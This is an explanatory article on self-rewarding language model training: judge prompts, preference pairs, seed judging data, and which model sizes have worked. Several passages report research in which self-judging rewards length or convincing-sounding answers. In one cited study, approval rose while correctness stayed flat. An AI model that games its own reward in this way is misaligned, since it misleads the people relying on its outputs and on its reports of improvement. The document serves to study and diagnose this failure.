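# Self-Rewarding Language Models: how well the starting model must follow instructions, and which model sizes have worked

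## How a model can be trained on its own judgements

A self-rewarding language model scores its own answers and then trains on the scores. It writes several answers to a request and grades each one using a written marking scheme. A training algorithm then makes answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely. The updated model repeats these steps. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024).

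### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that together assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first set these parameters by training the model to predict enormous amounts of existing writing. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues the text it is given rather than answering it.

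Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with off-topic text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further in how to respond to people, produces two sentences stating that Bush was president and when his terms began and ended.

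That further training usually starts with examples of requests and good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which companies often release with "Chat" or "Instruct" in the name. The tuning doesn't add parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which have the same architecture as GPT-3 and differ from it only in their fine-tuning on human data. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how well they follow instructions.

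### Learning from preferences

Good example answers are expensive to write, and it is often easier to ask people which of two answers they prefer. Such a comparison is called a preference pair, and it consists of a request and two answers, one marked as better than the other.

The older way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect many human comparisons and use them to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers train it to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred, then freeze it. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

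*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. For each pair, DPO adjusts the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one, and it measures that change against a frozen copy of the model from before training. The adjustment is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO requires neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, so it is much simpler to run.

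The DPO training procedure is the same whether a paid annotator, a larger model, or the model being trained picks the preferred response.

### Why replace the frozen reward model

Yuan and colleagues argued that in standard practice, a reward model trained on human preferences may get no better than the people who supplied them. They also objected that the reward model is frozen, so it cannot improve as the language model does. In the version published at a machine learning conference that July, they reworded the second objection to say that such reward models need still more human preference data to improve further. DPO is also limited by the size and quality of the human data.

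Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, and sometimes more than ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe another problem with freezing the reward model, which they call staleness. The reward model usually trains on answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning began. As reinforcement learning continues, the language model's answers become less like those, so the reward model ends up scoring kinds of text it never trained on.

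Self-Rewarding Language Models proposed using the same language model to answer prompts and to judge the answers. Because grading an answer is itself a matter of following instructions, training that makes the model better at following instructions might also make it a better judge, and each batch of preference pairs would then be more accurate than the last. This transfer was not guaranteed, but in the original experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter model, agreement with human rankings rose modestly over the rounds of training. Yuan and colleagues motivate the method with a broader claim, which they do not test, that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback.

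### One request, start to finish

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. (The request and answers are invented, but the procedure and marking scheme come from the paper.) The model writes four answers, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random.

The same model then receives a judge prompt, a written instruction to assess an answer and give it a score. It contains the request, one of the answers and a scheme worth up to five points. The first point is for relevance and the next for covering a substantial part of the question. A third goes to an answer that deals usefully with the basics, a fourth to one that is direct, well organised and clearly written as an AI assistant would write it, and the last to an expert answer with nothing superfluous in it. The model writes a short justification and ends with a number. It does this separately for each answer:

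| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Explains why wine stains cotton, but not how to remove the stain | 1 |
| Says to blot the stain and stops there | 2 |
| Gives a method that works, in the form of a blogger's anecdote about a dinner party | 3 |
| Sets out the steps in order and warns against the tumble dryer, at slightly too much length | 4 |

The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, with the ordered steps as the better answer and the chemistry lesson as the worse one. The other two answers go unused. If all four had scored the same, the request would have produced no pair. DPO then adjusts the parameters to make the ordered steps more probable relative to the chemistry lesson. A single pair changes very little, so a round uses thousands of requests. The updated model then writes and scores the answers for the next round.

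The same network, with the same parameters, is given two different prompts to act as both the student that learns and the teacher that marks, as people often describe the two roles in this kind of training. "Student model" is still a useful name for the model in training, though it also does the marking.

The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody checks the answers against facts about laundry. If the model had given the chemistry lesson five points because it was long and sounded learned, DPO would have trained the model just as strongly to write chemistry lessons.

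The improvement seems to come mostly from selecting the model's better answers. A model that gives a good answer one time in four can learn to give it more often if it can pick that answer out. Yuan and colleagues' model improved in most categories of request but not in mathematics and logical reasoning, and they similarly concluded that the training mainly helped it make better use of knowledge it already had.

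### How this differs from other AI feedback

Language models were trained on a machine's preferences before 2024. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers against a short list of written principles. They trained a separate preference model on these harmlessness comparisons and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. This family of methods is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the standard form, which Lee and colleagues tested at Google, an off-the-shelf model labels the pairs, a separate reward model learns from the labels, and the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains. This method worked about as well as human feedback. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to a baseline model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for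 the version trained on human labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model and asking the off-the-shelf model to score responses from 1 to 10 during training. In one experiment, on helpful dialogue, the scoring model was an exact copy of the language model as it stood at the start of training. This is very close to self-rewarding training, except that the copy never changed. In the self-rewarding loop, the judge is the model being trained, so it changes every round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, counts self-rewarding training as the first widely noted training loop that is recursive in this full sense.

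A changing judge can get worse as well as better. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers, does not, and in this loop it passes to the next judge.

### Measuring the result from outside

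For the same reason, the model's own scores are poor evidence that it has improved. Most of the work on self-rewarding training relies on an outside test, AlpacaEval 2. The model and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both answer a fixed set of 805 requests, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares their answers. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, so 50% means the model is level with GPT-4 Turbo.

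Longer answers can easily inflate the raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to change their length. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be as detailed as possible. They therefore fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate what the win rate would be if both sides' answers were equally long. This length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% in the same experiment, so it is the better number to use where a paper reports it.

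How closely AlpacaEval 2 tracks human opinion is less certain than it used to be. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports only 0.746, for 23 models and a version of the Arena ranking that corrects for style. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and the ranking both differ, but small gaps on AlpacaEval 2 still call for some caution. Scores also depend on the judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, uses GPT-4.1 in place of the earlier judge, so its scores should not be compared directly with older ones.

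### What the student needs, and whether it has to be large

To score an answer in this loop, the model is given a prompt and has to read a marking scheme, apply it to a request and its answer, and finish with a number in the required format. Yuan and colleagues explicitly treat this evaluation as an instruction-following task. A base model may simply continue writing the marking scheme, while a weak instruction-tuned model may produce a correctly formatted number that has little to do with the answer. The starting model therefore needs some of the ability that the loop is supposed to improve. How much does it need, and does that take a large model?

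In *CREAM*, an October 2024 paper on self-rewarding training for models of around 7 billion parameters, Wang, He and colleagues wrote that prompting a model to score its own answers "may only be feasible for larger and advanced LLMs", such as Llama 70B. They argued that smaller models, such as Llama 7B, can't follow complex instructions or reason well enough to do this. They instead scored answers using the probabilities the model assigns to them.

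But *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024) had already reported a counterexample. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to act as its own judge, improved when trained with either the paper's extended version of the loop or a version close to the original.

An 8-billion-parameter model is only slightly larger than a 7-billion-parameter one, so size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Llama 3 is a newer generation than the Llama models that Wang and colleagues mention. The 8-billion-parameter model had also been through instruction tuning, and the researchers gave it examples of how to judge before the first round. Any of these could have made the difference, and the phrase "larger and advanced" conflates at least two of them.

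Model size may still matter. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) cites a 41% drop in performance on RewardBench 2, a test of how well models judge answers, when the judge has 8 billion parameters or fewer. The paper suggests that small models may be relatively better at generating text than at judging it, which would be a weakness in a method that relies on the model's judgement to select answers. However, *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports a related method in which a frozen copy of a 9-billion-parameter model did all the scoring for that model's training. Improving the reward during training added 10.3 points over training the answers alone. The judge never trained on its own scores, so the result doesn't show how well a judge of that size would work if it changed every round.

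## What the starting model must already be able to do

The starting model must write answers that differ in quality, give scores that a program can read, spread those scores over the scale, rank better answers above worse ones, and apply all the criteria in the judge prompt at once. A model can have some of these abilities and lack others, so "follows instructions well enough to judge" is hard to check as a single requirement. Most of these failures leave the loop with too little training data. Bad ranking is worse because it produces plenty of training data that favors worse answers.

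### Writing answers that differ in quality

The training loop learns from the difference in quality between the best and worst of several answers to the same request. If a model writes four equally good answers, even a perfect judge can't find a useful pair among them. Either the scores are equal and the request produces no training pair, or small random differences in scoring decide which answer counts as better, and DPO trains on noise.

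The useful requests are the ones the model gets right some of the time, because its answers must differ in more than wording. A model that always or never gives correct advice on treating a wine stain will produce four answers of the same quality in different words.

A stronger model may judge better, but its own answers can also be harder to judge. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 842 instructions and 6,011 answers. All the answers to a given instruction came from one model, as they do in the self-rewarding loop. Judges did worse on answers from stronger models, probably because those answers were better overall and varied less.

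### Giving a score that a program can read

The starting model must be able to grade answers in a fixed format so that the training script can extract the score. The original judge prompt tells the model to end with the word "Score" and a total. If the model only writes a comment such as "I'd call this a decent effort", or answers the request instead of grading the answer, the script can't extract a score and has to drop the answer being graded.

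Most instruction-tuned models can follow a required output format. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on formatting before checking whether their verdicts were correct. They kept the models that produced valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, in at least 90% of replies. Only seven failed, one with 3 billion parameters and six of the seven with 1.5 billion or fewer.

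Models made more formatting errors on longer material. With the most elaborate prompt and two questions and two answers per entry, models with up to 32 billion parameters commonly got the format right only 74–85% of the time. The problem with Llama 3.3 70B was instead that it sometimes refused to grade harmful text.

But a readable score doesn't show that the model did what the prompt asked. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of five sizes the same questions under both the usual instruction and one that conflicted with habit, which asked the model to pick a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return twice the correct number. For the questions a model answered correctly under the usual instruction, they counted how often it gave the same answer under the conflicting one. On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks,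 they measured the model's preference only among the permitted answers, so bad formatting couldn't affect the result.

On a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the models ignored the conflicting instruction this often:

| Parameters | Correct under the usual instruction | Ignored the conflicting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70% | 96% |
| 2 billion | 81% | 98% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 81% |
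| 9 billion | 93% | 25% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 4% |

Failure rates didn't always fall as models got larger. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model failed 18% of the time and the 9-billion-parameter model only 5%. The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal for mid-sized models. On science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across three wordings.

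Judging similarly requires the model to override a habit, since the prompt contains a user's question and the model must grade an answer to it instead of answering it. Farajidizaji and Raina didn't test grading and used only one model family, so this is only an analogy, but it is still a good reason not to trust a small model as a judge just because its scores are neatly formatted.

### Using the whole scale

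A judge that gives every answer a 4 produces readable scores but no preference pairs, because a pair needs two answers with different scores. Yuan and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their 70-billion-parameter model, which gave many answers a 4.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows how common ties can be. The experiment used pairs of answers in which one was already marked as better, and had models score each answer separately from 1 to 5. It reports how often the better answer scored strictly higher, and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between those two figures is the share of ties:

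| Judge | Better answer scored higher | Tie | Better answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |

If ties count as successes, Llama's success rate as a judge is 92.6% and InternLM's is 85.9%. But when they rated one answer above the other, Llama was right about 87% of the time and InternLM about 55%, barely better than guessing. A judge that often gives ties can therefore score well on this measure even if it is very poor at telling which answer is better.

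A wider scoring scale doesn't necessarily help. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model interviewed ten candidate models and gave each one 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. *You're Hired* addressed this by showing the interviewer the candidates side by side and telling it to look for differences.

Judges can also use too narrow a range of scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve models with human markers on 977 exam essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. On average the models marked the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, though any noisy marker would produce some of this effect when essays are sorted by another marker's scores. The models also differed in overall severity, from 30 points too generous to 189 points too harsh. Uniform severity is harmless in the self-rewarding loop, which only compares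 answers to the same request, because taking a point off every answer doesn't change their order.

### Putting better answers above worse ones

A judge that consistently approves of a certain kind of bad answer will train the model to produce more of them.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 models trained on school mathematics problems using their own verdicts as the reward, with their reasoning suppressed and no correct answers provided. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The judge was already poor before training, since at least 52 of every 100 answers were wrong but approved. Checking its verdicts against known answers would have revealed the problem.

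How well small models judge depends on the kind of judging, and they do fairly well at yes-or-no verdicts. After the formatting test, Biskupski and Kleber had the remaining models decide, for instance, whether a text was harmful or whether a statement was true. The full test had 534 items, labelled by one person. They scored accuracy with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They concluded that models with 32 billion parameters or more, and a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 14B, agree closely with human judgement.

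The test gives only limited support for a 32-billion-parameter threshold. Only five of the openly available models tested were that large, and three of them reached the final twelve. The researchers dropped one of the others mainly because it was slow, and Mixtral 8x7B, with 46.7 billion parameters, didn't score well enough. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B also reached the final twelve, but small models needed an F1 score of only 0.85, while larger ones needed more than 0.9.

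Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found even less difference between sizes. They tested how well 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters could tell whether an answer was right. Qwen3 4B was correct 87.8% of the time, and the best 14-billion-parameter model 89.6%. Model generation also mattered, as Qwen3 1.7B reached 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of the older and much larger Qwen2.5 7B. However, these judges were given the correct answer, which a self-rewarding model doesn't have.

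Scoring on a scale is harder than judging an answer right or wrong. When the same 16 judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, the five that agreed best with human ratings reached rank correlations of only 0.45 to 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Phi-4, the best of the judges at right-or-wrong verdicts, came ninth at grading conversations when its grades were compared with those of two much larger models. Accuracy at checking answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can give useful scores out of five.

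Having a model score the same answers repeatedly doesn't reveal whether it is a poor judge either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B each scored 300 answers three times with the same rubric. Each model's scores were much the same every time, but their correlation with the ratings of nine human annotators was only 0.34 for Qwen and 0.28 for Llama.

### How the judge prompt changes the task

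The same model can rank well or badly depending on how the prompt describes the scale. Yuan and colleagues began with a five-point prompt from earlier work that described each mark as a category to choose from. They replaced it with the scheme from the wine-stain example, in which the model adds up points. Both prompts ask for a justification of up to 100 words and then a score, and both aim at much the same idea of a good answer:

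| Mark | Additive prompt: add a point if the answer... | Multiple-choice prompt: choose this mark if the answer... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | is relevant and gives some information, even if incomplete | is incomplete, vague or off-topic, or reads like a forum post or someone's personal experience |
| 2 | covers a substantial part of the question without settling it | covers most of the request, but only indirectly |
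| 3 | deals usefully with the basics, whoever seems to have written it | is complete and helpful, but reads like a blog or web page |
| 4 | sounds like an AI assistant and is direct, full and well organised | sounds like an AI assistant and is clear and complete, with small flaws |
| 5 | shows expert knowledge, suits the user and has nothing superfluous | is a perfect, expert answer from an AI assistant |

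"Self-Rewarding Language Models" tested both on Llama 2 70B after tuning it on 3,200 human-written answers, with no examples of judging. The test data came from a public collection in which people had ranked an average of 2.85 answers to each request.

| Measure | Additive | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy (pairs in the same order as the human ranking) | 65.1% | 26.6% |
| Requests with every answer in the human order | 10.1% | 1.1% |
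| Answers scored 5 that people had ranked best | 39.6% | 23.5% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.25 | -0.18 |

Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that the model struggled to break the multiple-choice task into smaller questions about separate aspects of the answer. With the additive prompt, the model can check whether the answer is relevant, then whether it covers enough of the question, and add up the points as it goes. With the multiple-choice prompt, it has to compare the answer with five descriptions at once, each combining several conditions, and choose the best overall fit.

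The multiple-choice prompt's categories also overlap. It lists personal experience from a blog both as a reason to give a 1 and as a typical feature of an answer that deserves a 3, so the answer about wine stains, which gives a working method as a blogger's anecdote, could fit either category. Under the additive prompt, that answer earns the first three points whatever its style and misses only the later ones. Yuan and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from adding up points and how much from clearer descriptions.

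Ties may partly explain why the multiple-choice prompt's accuracy of 26.6% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. If a tie counts as a failure, a judge that gives every answer a 4 has an accuracy of zero. But ties can't be the whole explanation, because they pull a correlation towards zero and can't push it below. The correlation of -0.18 means that the prompt also tended to put answers in the wrong order. The paper's definition of pairwise accuracy doesn't specify how to count a tie, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

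### Applying several criteria at once

A model can interpret each criterion in a rubric correctly and still fail to apply all of them when it judges answers. Self-rewarding training then doesn't teach it to meet the criteria it leaves out. For example, if it scores answers on relevance and organisation but ignores the word limit, it will learn to write relevant, well-organised answers of any length.

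*IF-RewardBench* measures this directly. Each instruction has a checklist of requirements, 5.4 on average. Language models drafted the requirements or earlier benchmarks supplied them, and people then corrected them. Human annotators marked which requirements each answer met, except those a script could check. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every requirement the other met and at least one more. Judges went through the same checklists, and Wen and colleagues compared the resulting order with the human one using the Kendall correlation, roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

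| Judge | Agreement with the human order (Kendall) | Finding broken requirements (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Different human annotators | 0.755 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.285 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.230 | 0.282 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.181 | 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.094 | 0.151 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.089 | 0.297 |

Larger models did better within each family, but the newer Qwen3 8B beat Qwen2.5 72B, which has nine times as many parameters. The open models' main weakness was leniency. Those in the table were far better at recognising requirements that an answer had met (F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.85) than ones it had broken. Instructions with more requirements were harder to judge.

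The judges did even worse when they compared two answers as a whole, without the checklist. Qwen3 32B fell from 0.285 to 0.129 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.238 to 0.054. This fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation of why adding up points helped.

*ACE-RL* (2025) found a similar advantage in training. A small model scored 71.3 on a writing test when a 4-billion-parameter judge checked separate requirements, and 59.6 when the same judge gave one overall score. With an 8-billion-parameter judge giving overall scores, the model scored only 61.3.

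Biskupski and Kleber found that longer prompts with worked examples helped models with 32 billion parameters or more, and also Qwen2.5 14B, but most smaller models did as well or better with simpler prompts. The additive prompt worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, but a smaller judge may need a shorter prompt, or one question at a time.

### A test to run before training

All of this can be measured before training, with a few hundred answers and some human work. The answers should come from the starting model, since it will have to judge its own answers. For example, the model could write four answers to each of 100 requests, and people could rank each set of four without seeing the model's scores. If people often can't tell the four apart, the answers don't vary enough and the other measurements hardly matter.

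The result can depend on who does the ranking. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares one set of model scores with ratings of the same 1,600 summaries by two groups of people, three experts and five crowdworkers. The rankers in this test should be people whose preferences the finished model is meant to satisfy. Having two of them rank some of the same sets helps show how much people agree with each other.

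The model then scores all 400 answers with the judge prompt. The results below are invented:

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Answers with a usable score | 388 of 400 (97%) |
| Answers given the most common score, 4 | 233 of 388 (60%) |
| Pairs with the same score | 248 of 564 (44%) |
| Untied pairs in the human order | 218 of 316 (69%) |
| ...where people preferred the longer answer | 150 of 177 (85%) |
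| ...where people preferred the shorter answer | 68 of 139 (49%) |

Four answers make six pairs, so 100 requests give 600 pairs. The 12 unusable scores were in 12 different requests, and each removed three pairs, which leaves 564.

The format is fine. The scores bunch at 4, so nearly half the pairs are ties, which wastes computation but can be offset with more requests. Pairwise accuracy is 69% if ties are left out and 39% if they count as failures, so any such figure needs the share of ties alongside it. With 316 pairs, the 69% is uncertain by at least five points either way. The loop trains only on the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each request, so the accuracy for those pairs alone would also be useful.

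The last two rows show the main problem, which can't be seen from the overall 69%. This judge does well when the better answer is longer, but performs at about chance when the better answer is shorter. Training on its scores would teach the model to write longer answers, whether or not the extra length helped.

There is no general pass mark for how accurately the starting model must judge responses. The original self-rewarding loop worked with a judge at 78.7% pairwise accuracy and brought smaller gains with one at 65.1%, but these results come from one model and one set of rankings.

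The nearest thing to a threshold comes from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They had Llama 3.1 8B judge its own answers on a safety task with yes-or-no verdicts, and measured how often it agreed with GPT-5. They then flipped some of the verdicts on purpose and ran three rounds of training from each starting point:

| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in the share of good answers after three rounds |
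|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts flipped) | +2.3 points |
| about 81% | +0.3 points |
| between 81% and 72% | -6.1 points |
| about 72% | -13.3 points |

Much of the decline happened because the judge changed along with the model. In runs that started at 72% agreement, the share of good answers fell another 12.8 points after the first round, but only 0.1 points when the researchers froze the judge.

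Zhu and colleagues found that the threshold shifts with the model and the task, so this result does not establish 85% as a pass mark. Agreement on yes-or-no verdicts also differs from pairwise accuracy, and it can be high even when the judge is useless. GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the model's answers as good before training, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with it 89.9% of the time but produced no preference pairs.

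The sensible next step for the invented model is to reword the judge prompt and score the same 400 answers again. This needs no new human work, and Yuan and colleagues' comparison shows how much the wording can matter. If no wording raises the figure for shorter answers well above 50%, the model isn't ready to train on its own scores.

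## Preparing the starting model to answer and to judge

If a model fails this test, its developers can teach it to judge before the first round. Yuan and colleagues also had to teach theirs to answer, because they began with the base version of Llama 2 70B, which only continues text. They trained it on two small sets of examples together. The seed answer data contained 3,200 requests with human-written answers, and the seed judging data contained 1,630 completed judge prompts.

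### Seed answer data

Both sets come from Open Assistant, a public collection of requests in which people wrote and ranked several answers to each. For the answer data, Yuan and colleagues took English examples from the first turn of conversations, and only the top-ranked answers. They followed the selection in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), which tuned Llama models with 7, 33 and 65 billion parameters on 3,200 such examples. The multiple-choice judge prompt they tried and dropped came from the same paper.

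The researchers also trained a copy of the base model on the answer data alone, as a baseline. They used this model to compare the two judge prompts.

### Seed judging data

A judging example needs a score out of five and a written justification, but Open Assistant has rankings and neither of these. Yuan and colleagues had the answer-tuned model write both, giving it the judge prompt with a request and one of the human-written answers to that request. They kept only the assessments where the order of the model's scores matched the human ranking.

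Suppose people ranked three answers about the wine stain in the order A, B, C. The model's assessments go into the training set only if its scores give the same order. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 for A, B and C would pass, as would 5, 4 and 3, but 3, 4 and 1 would not. Because the filter checks only the order, it can't detect a 4 that should have been a 3, or a justification that makes no sense.

Yuan and colleagues also discarded some of the examples scored 4, because that score was so common that the model could have learned to guess it. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for evaluation, none of which overlapped with the answer data.

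The preparation uses human rankings to select the 3,200 answers the model learns to imitate and to decide which of its own judgements it learns from. Nobody ranks answers for the model during the self-rewarding rounds that follow.

The filter also removes the hard cases, where the model most needed training, because it keeps only those the model already got right. Yuan and colleagues don't specify how strict the filter was. On held-out requests, the answer-tuned model's full ranking of the answers matched the human ranking only 10.1% of the time, so a filter that required a full match might have removed about nine in ten requests.

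A later recipe avoids this by using a stronger judge. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) took the 2,000 most variable examples from UltraFeedback, a collection with four answers to each request. It used GPT-4o to assess the answers and kept only the examples where GPT-4o ranked them in the same order as the existing ratings. The order filter is the same, but the starting model now learns to judge from another company's model.

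### What the judging data added

| Measure | Answer data only | Answer and judging data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% |
| Requests with every answer in the human order | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Answers scored 5 that people had ranked best | 39.6% | 41.5% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Pairwise accuracy rose by 13.6 points, while the other measures moved much less. Ties could explain the larger gain. If ties count as failures, a model that used to tie 27% of pairs and now picks a winner at random would gain about as much without judging any better. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often either model gave ties, so the gain may overstate how much the model's judgment improved. The test also used human-written answers from the same collection as the training examples, whereas in the training loop the model grades its own answers.

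Learning to judge didn't make the model worse at answering. Yuan and colleagues trained one version with judging data and one without, then had GPT-4 compare their answers to 256 requests. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, and a disagreement between the orders counted as a tie. The version with judging data won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 30.9%. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, judging data raised the share of correct answers from 50.7% to 60.3%. But the two versions scored 3.05 and 3.00 on the mathematics questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 marks out of ten, so the arithmetic gain may not mean much.

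Yuan and colleagues suggest that answering and judging didn't interfere with each other because their training examples differed. When they mapped the training texts by similarity, the judging examples lay well apart from ordinary requests.

### The run without judging data

The most direct evidence of how much the loop depends on this preparation is in an appendix, where Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment starting from the answer-tuned model. They used the same number of new requests as in the main experiment and ran two rounds of self-scored training.

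The model didn't always follow the score format, and when it did, its scores typically converged on 4. That left the loop with very little to train on:

| Usable preference pairs | Without judging data | With judging data |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 541 | 3,964 |
| Second round | 429 | 6,942 |

(The evaluation set also has 541 examples, apparently by coincidence.)

The model still improved, beating the answer-tuned baseline after one round and by a wider margin after two. But it did much worse than the model trained on judging data, which after two rounds won 62.5% of its comparisons with the same baseline and lost 9.8%. The gap between the two models widened from the first round to the second.

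Yuan and colleagues call judging data "not strictly necessary", and this run supports that claim in a narrow sense, since the loop made some progress without any examples of judging. But the answer-tuned model could already rank answers to some extent, so the run doesn't show that a starting model can do without the ability to judge. Yuan and colleagues report no run that starts from the raw base model or uses a smaller model.

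It is also unclear why the gains were smaller. Judging data gave the loop more pairs and probably better ones, and Yuan and colleagues didn't separate the two effects, as they could have by training the fully prepared model on only 541 pairs. If the only problem was too few pairs, using about seven times as many requests in the first round and sixteen times as many in the second would fix it. But the falling yield is a bad sign, because training the model to write better answers evidently didn't teach it to keep to the format or to spread its scores.

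Today's instruction-tuned models would probably have less trouble with the format, but bunched scores are still common.

### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

Developers can also start from a model that already answers well and teach it only to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the original judging data but not the answer data. This training raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.92% to 25.47% before any self-scored round. The true gain may be smaller. When the researchers tested the untouched model themselves, it scored 24.57%, probably because they used a different prompt template. They report no run without judging data, so it isn't clear whether this model needed any.

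The answer-tuned Llama 2 70B wrote the justifications and scores in the judging data, so the 8-billion-parameter model learned to grade from a model almost nine times its size.

Yuan and colleagues define their initial model as the base Llama-2-70B with no fine-tuning. They used Llama-2-70B-Chat, Meta's instruction-tuned version, only to write new requests for the rounds. In an appendix to *CREAM*, Wang and colleagues mistakenly write that the original loop started from the chat version.

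The mistake makes the method look more demanding than it was. The chat version was trained using more than a million human annotations, while the model that entered the loop had been fine-tuned on fewer than 5,000 examples. That model was weaker than the chat version, with a raw win rate of 9.94% on AlpacaEval 2 against 13.87%. One round of self-scored training raised its win rate to 15.38%.

The same appendix contains a useful test of base models at a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues took Llama 3 8B without any post-training, tuned it on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples and ran two rounds of self-rewarding training. In their main experiments they had put an already tuned Llama 3 through the same steps. They ran both the plain loop and their own version, CREAM, which trusts its preference pairs less when successive versions of the model rank the answers differently. The figures are average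 accuracies over five tests of science, social reasoning and arithmetic:

| Stage | Base model | Already tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 21.58% | 79.85% |
| After seed answer data | 34.52% | 80.24% |
| Plain loop, one round | 33.62% | 80.99% |
| Plain loop, two rounds | 35.55% | 80.71% |
| CREAM, one round | 35.52% | 81.72% |
| CREAM, two rounds | 42.67% | 83.37% |

Training on the seed answer data raised the base model's accuracy by 13 points and the tuned model's by less than half a point. Most of the base model's gain came from arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 4% to 51%. The plain loop then added only one point over two rounds, after a small loss in the first, while CREAM added eight. Even so, the base model finished at barely half the tuned model's starting accuracy, so neither version of the loop came close to making up for the missing instruction tuning.

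Wang and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding methods can work on a base model after slight tuning. Their test is only indirect evidence for a loop that uses a judge prompt, because they scored answers by implicit reward, meaning how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the initial one. That calculation doesn't require the model to read a marking scheme, so a model could improve this way and still be unable to grade answers.

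An instruction-tuned model is therefore the better choice if the main goal is a good result, but a base model makes for a cleaner experiment because researchers know exactly which examples taught it to answer and to judge. The developers of an "Instruct" model may already have trained it on judging or on another model's preferences, so the loop might only bring out abilities the model gained from that earlier training.

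### Training judging as a general ability

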